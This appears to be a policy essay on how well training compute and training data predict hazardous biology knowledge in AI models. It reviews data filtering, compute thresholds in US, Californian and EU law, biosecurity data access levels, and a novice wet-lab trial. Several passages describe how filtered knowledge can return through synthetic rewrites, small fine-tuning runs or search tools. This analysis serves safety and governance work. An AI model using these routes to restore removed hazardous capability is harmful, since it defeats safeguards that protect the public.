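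Synthetic text is harder to check because it can present the same facts in an unfamiliar form. O'Brien and colleagues had labelled examples for training their classifier, but nearly all were scientific papers, and they worried that it would miss the same information in a lecture or an exam question. They therefore had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too. A developer who filters synthetic data with a classifier trained only on papers could miss a lot of dangerous text.

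Whether synthetic text restores missing knowledge depends on its subject and on what the model that wrote it knows. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study in which Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 500 million parameters to imitate another model on filtered data. The unwanted capability stayed suppressed, so learning from another model does not by itself restore everything a filter removed. But text written by a model that knows the subject could restore removed facts, as may have happened with gpt-oss.

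Later training can improve a model's performance on a removed subject even when the new data contains nothing on that subject. This happened when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on measurements of non-viral proteins. Training on general Wikipedia text had no comparable effect on the filtered language models. The protein measurements were much closer to the test, since they involved the same task on related molecules. A developer who filters out virology and then trains intensively on the rest of molecular biology may therefore get a model that does better on virology than tests run straight after pretraining would suggest.

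## How well can compute forecast danger in one domain?

Training compute is a fairly good predictor of a model's reasoning ability and common knowledge. It can't predict whether the model will know the rare details of one dangerous subject, because that depends much more on the training data. Neither compute nor data predicts harm well, since someone still has to use the knowledge. Governments have nevertheless written compute thresholds into law, mainly because developers can estimate compute before a model exists.

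### Laws that set a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set two (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Their reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined lasting ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (*House Document 119-28*, 2025).

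The thresholds differed a thousandfold solely because of the type of training data. But the rule depended only on whether the data was mainly biological sequences, not on which organisms they came from. A developer who removed every viral protein from a protein model's training data would still have faced the lower threshold. A model trained on 40% DNA sequences and 60% ordinary text would have faced the higher one.

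The order also called for a National Academies study of the security risks of training AI on pathogen data that the government holds or funds. It told agencies to review whether releasing their own data could help someone develop weapons.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It has no lower threshold for biological models.

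EU law still presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

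The EU law also allows for evidence other than compute. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. One factor it must consider is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", according to the list reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The compute formula already includes the number of tokens, so only "quality" could cover hazardous content, and the wording does not refer to any particular subject, such as virology.

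According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute is close to a strong predictor of general capability, but not of knowledge of one subject. The table compares the thresholds with some models from earlier sections.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Threshold under the 2023 US order | Above it? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
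|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein models | 5.7 × 10^21 | 10^23 | no | no |
| O'Brien and colleagues' text models | 2.3 × 10^22 | 10^26 | no | no |
| Largest ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^23 | yes | no |
| Largest Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^23 | yes | no |
| Beam (pretraining only) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | no | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | yes | yes |

The first two rows each include filtered and unfiltered models, which no compute threshold can separate. ESM3 and Evo 2 might fall outside the EU rule even with ten times the compute, because the rule applies only to general-purpose models.

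Beam may be closer to the EU threshold than the table suggests. Its main round of reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as many chip-days as its pretraining. If every chip-day involved the same number of operations, the total would be

3.3 × 10^24 × (1 + 2.2) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the line. The true total is probably lower, because chips usually perform fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they train on it. But Beam's legal status could depend on which of these operations regulators count.

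### Is compute a useful first screen?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first screen. A regulator would use compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what to do. They think arguing over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds is misguided, because regulators can use both. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that lawmakers keep choosing compute because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

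The AI researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The paper also lists ways to make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. A developer can let the model do more computation while it answers, train it on a larger model's outputs, or fine-tune it.

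Extra computation when a model answers should help with reasoning much more than with recall, because a model can't recall a fact it never stored, however long it thinks. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. It also notes that the gains can level off, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase.

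Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for forecasting hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues raised their filtered models' biology scores by fine-tuning them with 0.06% more compute, an increase that a regulator who looked only at total compute would hardly notice.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. It adds that if the law only requires developers to register their models, mistakes lead to some unnecessary paperwork at worst. This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Those are the main worry in biology, where useful models can be very small.

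A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can raise the threshold, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But this wouldn't change what a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows, so if the model was worth checking for hazardous biology before the change, it still would be afterwards.

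Researchers have suggested other measures to use alongside raw compute. Heim and Koessler think "effective compute", which also accounts for improvements in training methods, is highly promising. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) considers how widely a model spreads. But a model trained on virology papers could have the same effective compute and number of users as an otherwise identical model trained without them.

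A better supplement would be to ask the developer about its training data. The developer can sample the data it plans to use before the run begins, so a regulator could ask about compute and data at the same time. The answers about data would be harder to verify, because cloud providers have records of chip use but no outside company has a comparable record of training data.

### Controlling access to the data

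Some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous biological data before anyone trains a model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (most biological data) | None, or optional monitoring |
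| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

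At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would run their code on a secure computer instead of downloading the data, and staff or software would check any results before release. Models trained there on very hazardous data would also have to stay in that environment. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

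More than 100 researchers have called for controls of this kind, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an introduction to an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, estimates that the proposal would restrict about 1% of biological data. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology work at the think tank RAND, points out that scientists already use human genome data under similar arrangements. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access for a wider range of US biological data, partly because so much of it is now held in separate collections that don't work together.

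Data levels could also improve forecasting. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarizes a National Academies report, says good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, and describes biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities. If that is right, a large new dataset on how viral mutations affect transmissibility would be an earlier warning than a large new training run. A board that classified such datasets before scientists collected them would know when to expect new datasets.

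The proposal assumes that a model must train on data closely related to a dangerous capability to acquire it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong, because some models can already predict how well viruses function using only their sequences, without laboratory measurements. They say the levels would need revision if models could generalize well enough from ordinary sequences. Protein experiments by Maiwald, who also co-wrote the proposal, and his colleagues only partly support the assumption, since larger models still improved somewhat on viral proteins without training on any viral data.

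The controls would apply only to newly created data. Most of the sequences that developers have filtered out of protein models are already public, and nobody can withdraw them. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says her concern isn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The levels cover datasets, so they would do little to stop a chatbot from learning virology from journal articles.

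Another objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020 and that vaccine developers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research from those weeks might have fallen under levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An exemption that began automatically when doctors reported a new human virus would avoid the delay, but it would also release data when the case for restricting it might be strongest.

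### Do high scores mean practical help?

Even a perfect forecast of a model's knowledge would not be a forecast of harm. Suppose that compute has a correlation of 0.9 with a knowledge score, and that the score has a correlation of 0.5 with how much the model helps people in a laboratory. Both figures are invented. If the relationships are linear and compute affects laboratory help only through knowledge, its correlation with help is

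0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Squaring this gives 0.20, so compute would account for only about 20% of the variation in practical help. Nobody has measured the second correlation, but one large experiment suggests it may not be high.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

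The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference of one person is weak evidence about the models' effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

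Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

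The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

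The participants' experience helps explain why the models' high test scores didn't lead to more success. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

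The trial may also understate what models can do now. Its participants had four hours of training in prompting and used models from mid-2025. Newer models reason better and can use more tools. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step among many in an attack, which would also require materials, testing and a way to release the agent.

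This experiment compared people with and without models. It didn't compare models trained with different amounts of compute or on different data, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from compute or from data. The internet group could also look up many of the facts that a data filter would remove, which suggests that any advantage of the models came more from explaining and organizing information than from storing it.

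### The risk levels that developers declare

Developers now base their own risk levels on tests of the finished model. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out a similar danger.

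By 2026 these judgements affected which model answered a question. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want access to advanced capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of these models, so outsiders can only estimate it. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated only "medium" for chemical and biological risks. If so, the declared risk rose while compute fell. OpenAI had changed its rating system in between, so the two labels aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5 also had much more training in reasoning than GPT-4.5, which may matter more than total compute for the kind of help the tests measure.

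Test-based levels also have weaknesses. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a person build a real weapon, so developers have to infer this from written tests and partial experiments. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said there was no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology. A declared level is still better evidence than a compute figure, because the tests at least cover the relevant subject.

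### A forecast for four models

In a hypothetical comparison, two small models are each trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP and two large ones with 2 × 10^26. One model of each size is trained on ordinary web data, and the other on the same kind of data with hazardous biology filtered out. All four follow the rule of twenty training tokens per parameter. Documents average 1,000 tokens, one in 10 million states a certain rare technical detail before filtering, and the filter misses 1% of the documents that state it.

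| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Expected exposures to the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, filtered | 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.26 |
| Small, unfiltered | 13 billion | 260 billion | 26 |
| Large, filtered | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 26 |
| Large, unfiltered | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 2,600 |

Both large models would be above the EU threshold and both small ones below it. A forecast based on compute alone is therefore the same for two models of the same size, and how wrong it is for each depends on the training data.

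Judging by its compute, the small filtered model should reason weakly, recall rare facts poorly and give little practical help. This forecast is probably right, since the model is unlikely to train on the detail even once. The developer would still have to check the data it added late in training. With a search tool, the model could answer a simple question if it found the right document, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did when given an abstract. It would probably struggle to choose between dozens of conflicting documents.

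Compute gives the same forecast for the small unfiltered model, but underestimates how much that model has learned about the removed subject. At 26 exposures, the model would probably learn some of the more common details and miss many of the rare ones. A forecaster would need to know how much specialist text the data included and whether that text stated each fact in several ways. The model's reasoning would be no better than the filtered model's, so it would not be much more useful in a laboratory. Search would remove most of its advantage, because both small models could then retrieve the same documents.

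For the large unfiltered model, compute predicts strong reasoning and good recall, and the forecast should hold for almost any broad set of web data. The model sees the detail more than 1,000 times, the number of exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached full capacity. The forecaster mainly needs to know that the developer didn't choose unusually narrow data, such as mostly code. It is much less certain how much the model would help someone in practice. It should explain procedures and find errors better than the models in the 2025 trial, but its user would still need equipment, materials and manual skill. Search would add recent findings and details too rare for the model to store, and an agent that could read hundreds of papers might save its user a lot of time.

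The large filtered model is the hardest to forecast. A forecast based on compute would correctly predict strong reasoning, but its prediction of good recall for hazardous details could be badly wrong. If the filter missed nothing, the model could produce only the details it can infer from related material. If the filter missed 1%, the model would see the detail as often as the small unfiltered model does, and it has 100 times the parameters. Since larger models can learn rarer facts, it might recall the detail more reliably than the small model. The forecaster would need to know what share of the relevant text the filter missed, whether the misses were concentrated in one language or format, and what later training put back. Testing the finished model on the subject would be more reliable than estimating any of these.

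With search, the large filtered model would be almost as useful as its unfiltered counterpart on anything in public documents, although it might be slower because it lacks background knowledge. The filter would matter most for details that the model could neither infer nor look up, such as measurements held in a restricted database.
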